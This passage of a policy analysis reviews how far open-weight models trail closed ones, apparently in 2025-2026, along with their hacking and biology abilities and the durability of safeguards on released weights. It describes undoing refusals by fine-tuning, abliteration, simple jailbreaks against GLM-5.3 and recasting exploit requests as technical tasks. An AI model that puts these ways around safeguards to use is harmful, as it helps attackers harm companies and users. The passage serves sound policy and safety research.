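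Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public. It gave access to a consortium of dozens of organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws first, according to CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*. This was structured access on a large scale. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

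### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of such a head start depends on how soon an open model catches up. Epoch AI has measured the general lag several times and, more recently, the lag in hacking, and reports its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), tested individual models, and both found a lag of months. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

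| Evaluator | Date | Ability tested | Lag of the best open models, or of the model named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| UK AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Signal and Syntax | May 2026 | General | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
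| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

CAISI got its two figures for GLM-5.2 by matching it with the closed models it most resembled and counting the months between their releases. The estimates depend a good deal on the test. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was only five months behind on short hacking tasks but did worse on a long simulated attack than a model released seven months before it.

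The true gap may also be wider than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model.

Whatever the exact figure, withholding weights buys months. The examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested anything from no delay to about two years.

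Open models have reached at least one capability level that led a company to add safeguards. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier and was the first model OpenAI had treated as High for hacking. On longer attacks, though, GLM-5.2 got no further than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

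In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, brought out Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests that show both how far open models had come and what they still lacked:

- In an attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the most capable closed models had managed it in six or seven.
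- In a test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and it was deliberately built with a way in. Finishing the attack shows that a model can break into a small, badly protected company by itself if given initial access. It does not show whether a model could break into a well-defended bank or power grid. Progress was still fast. On a different test of long attacks, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed that summer.

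Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an obvious interest in this comparison. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 can evidently do the kind of work that made Anthropic hold Mythos Preview back, but probably less well.

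Nobody has published a comparable result for biology. In a CAISI test, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, but the test did not check whether the answers were right. General ability may be a rough indicator of biological skill. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, and GLM-5.1, an open model from April 2026, scores 149.9. If biological skill rises with general ability, people can already download models that are stronger in biology than Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its safeguards. That assumption is very uncertain and should be tested.

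### Safeguards on released weights

The claim that safeguards on published weights cannot be made to last has proved correct for trained refusals and filters. Removing dangerous material from the data before training has worked better, though it has limits.

The 2023 experiments had shown that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's refusals. In 2024 several groups tried to train models that would resist this, and one reported a method that withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Researchers including Xiangyu Qi and Peter Henderson, who had run one of the 2023 experiments, tested such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random starting point, could defeat them. An attacker may also be able to avoid fine-tuning by using abliteration, a technique that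 finds and deletes the pattern in a model's internal calculations that goes with refusing.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models had much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

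However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into a prompt, as a search tool would. The models were also small, so the result may not carry over to one capable enough to infer what was left out of its training data. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model trained without information about software flaws would be a poor programmer. Z.ai went in the opposite direction and trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

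A developer can also assume that safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-equipped attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in a programming environment.

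Even then, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields. The company's safety advisers agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This process was very close to the pre-release assessment, including fine-tuning, that Seger and colleagues had recommended in 2023, and it led OpenAI to publish gpt-oss.

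OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of its biology tests, another open model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would raise the biological ability of open models slightly at most. This is a fair way for a single company to apply marginal risk, and it also illustrates the rising baseline. The result applies to one model and the methods OpenAI tried, but an attacker in 2027 can still download gpt-oss and will have better tools.

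There is little evidence that other developers go to such lengths. Z.ai showed some caution with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first. It also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported. It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

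The safeguards that remained were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even with a published trick for getting around refusals. But it never refused to build an exploit when the request was presented as a technical task, so an attacker who left out the motive had no need to remove the safeguards.

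### Attackers and defenders

Attackers use open models, but it is still unclear whether open release has helped them more than it has helped defenders, or how much harm it has added.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models in hacking to be low, partly because they knew of no successful attack that had used one. That judgement is out of date. A security consultant told Axios that in June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Forum talk shows interest rather than damage, but on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI.

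The NCSC blamed the spread of automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These resellers illicitly sell access to models, so an attacker can use a closed model without being its developer's customer. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access. If nobody had published weights, some attackers would presumably have bought resold access instead.

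The agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new, that the tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools did add speed, persistence and low cost. For now, they are also noisy and easy to detect.

Open models probably make the most difference to cost. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but that may not matter to someone attacking thousands of poorly defended companies. These price differences matter more for automated attacks than for phishing, because an attack can use millions of tokens and an email only a few hundred.

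The best-documented AI-run espionage campaign used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The case supports both sides of the 2023 debate. Closed release did not stop the attackers, but it gave Anthropic records of their activity that the developer of an open model would not have had. Anthropic noticed the attackers in those records, closed their accounts and warned the victims.

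Open models have also made software patches, long an advantage for defenders, less reliable. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, each needing only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 apiece. Mozilla, which published the Joint Statement, develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can read a fix before most users have it. A closed model of the same ability could presumably do this too, but its developer could try to block or report such use.

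Defenders have used open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and the network company Cisco released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' safety practices, calls that overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

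Z.ai made a related argument for GLM-5.3, saying that advanced tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source programmers, not only to members of a closed consortium such as Anthropic's. This was a practical form of Howard's 2023 objection. It is somewhat persuasive, because Anthropic's partners were mostly very large organisations, while small groups maintain much of the software everyone depends on.

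Nobody has yet measured whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In early November, officials said that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's David Chismon expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature. He was talking about AI in general, so even if he is right, open models' contribution would need a separate estimate.

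### Safety research and competition

Defenders of openness were right that it would help research. UK AISI warns about the risks of open models but says that some safety research needs access to weights, including some of its own work on making models more transparent. Most of the studies of safeguards described above would have been impossible without published weights or the ability to train a model from scratch. Even Anthropic used open models from Alibaba and Meta to develop "persona vectors", a way to detect and adjust traits such as flattery inside a model, which it published in 2025.

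Government testers have benefited too. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's cooperation. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. The outside scrutiny that the Joint Statement promised has happened, though in these cases it often uncovered bad news about open models.

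The claim about competition largely proved correct, but not in the way its supporters had pictured. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Companies that never trained a leading model have built on open ones. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its own model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks sell access to Chinese open models.

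New developers have also entered the field. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and by summer 2026 it was publishing models a few months behind the best in the world. The companies with the best models still kept their weights private. The strongest open models came from China, which is awkward for the American and European signatories who had hoped to depend less on a few foreign suppliers. However, a supplier cannot cut off a business that has its own copy of the weights.

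Meta, whose LLaMA had started the argument, released its new model Muse Spark in April 2026 only through a hosted interface, according to Epoch AI's data. Holly Elmore had demanded that Meta stop publishing weights, and Meta withheld them for this model, though no law required it to.

### What the people involved have said since

Several people have moved away from their 2023 positions, though not all in the same direction. Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That May he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". OpenAI published gpt-oss three months later and in 2026 signed the letter against premature restrictions on open weights. But on 17 August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3, a competitor's product,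 by warning about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and gave safety as the reason. The senators had written to him in 2023 to ask whether Meta had guidelines for keeping its most capable models from the public. His 2025 statement was closer to an answer than anything Meta had said at the time of their letter.

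One contributor to the GovAI report and one to the MIT paper conceded early on that their evidence on biological risks had weaknesses, and no other authors have commented as directly on their own documents. Three years later, the danger they warned about is easiest to demonstrate in hacking, where critics of restraint had expected defenders to do best.
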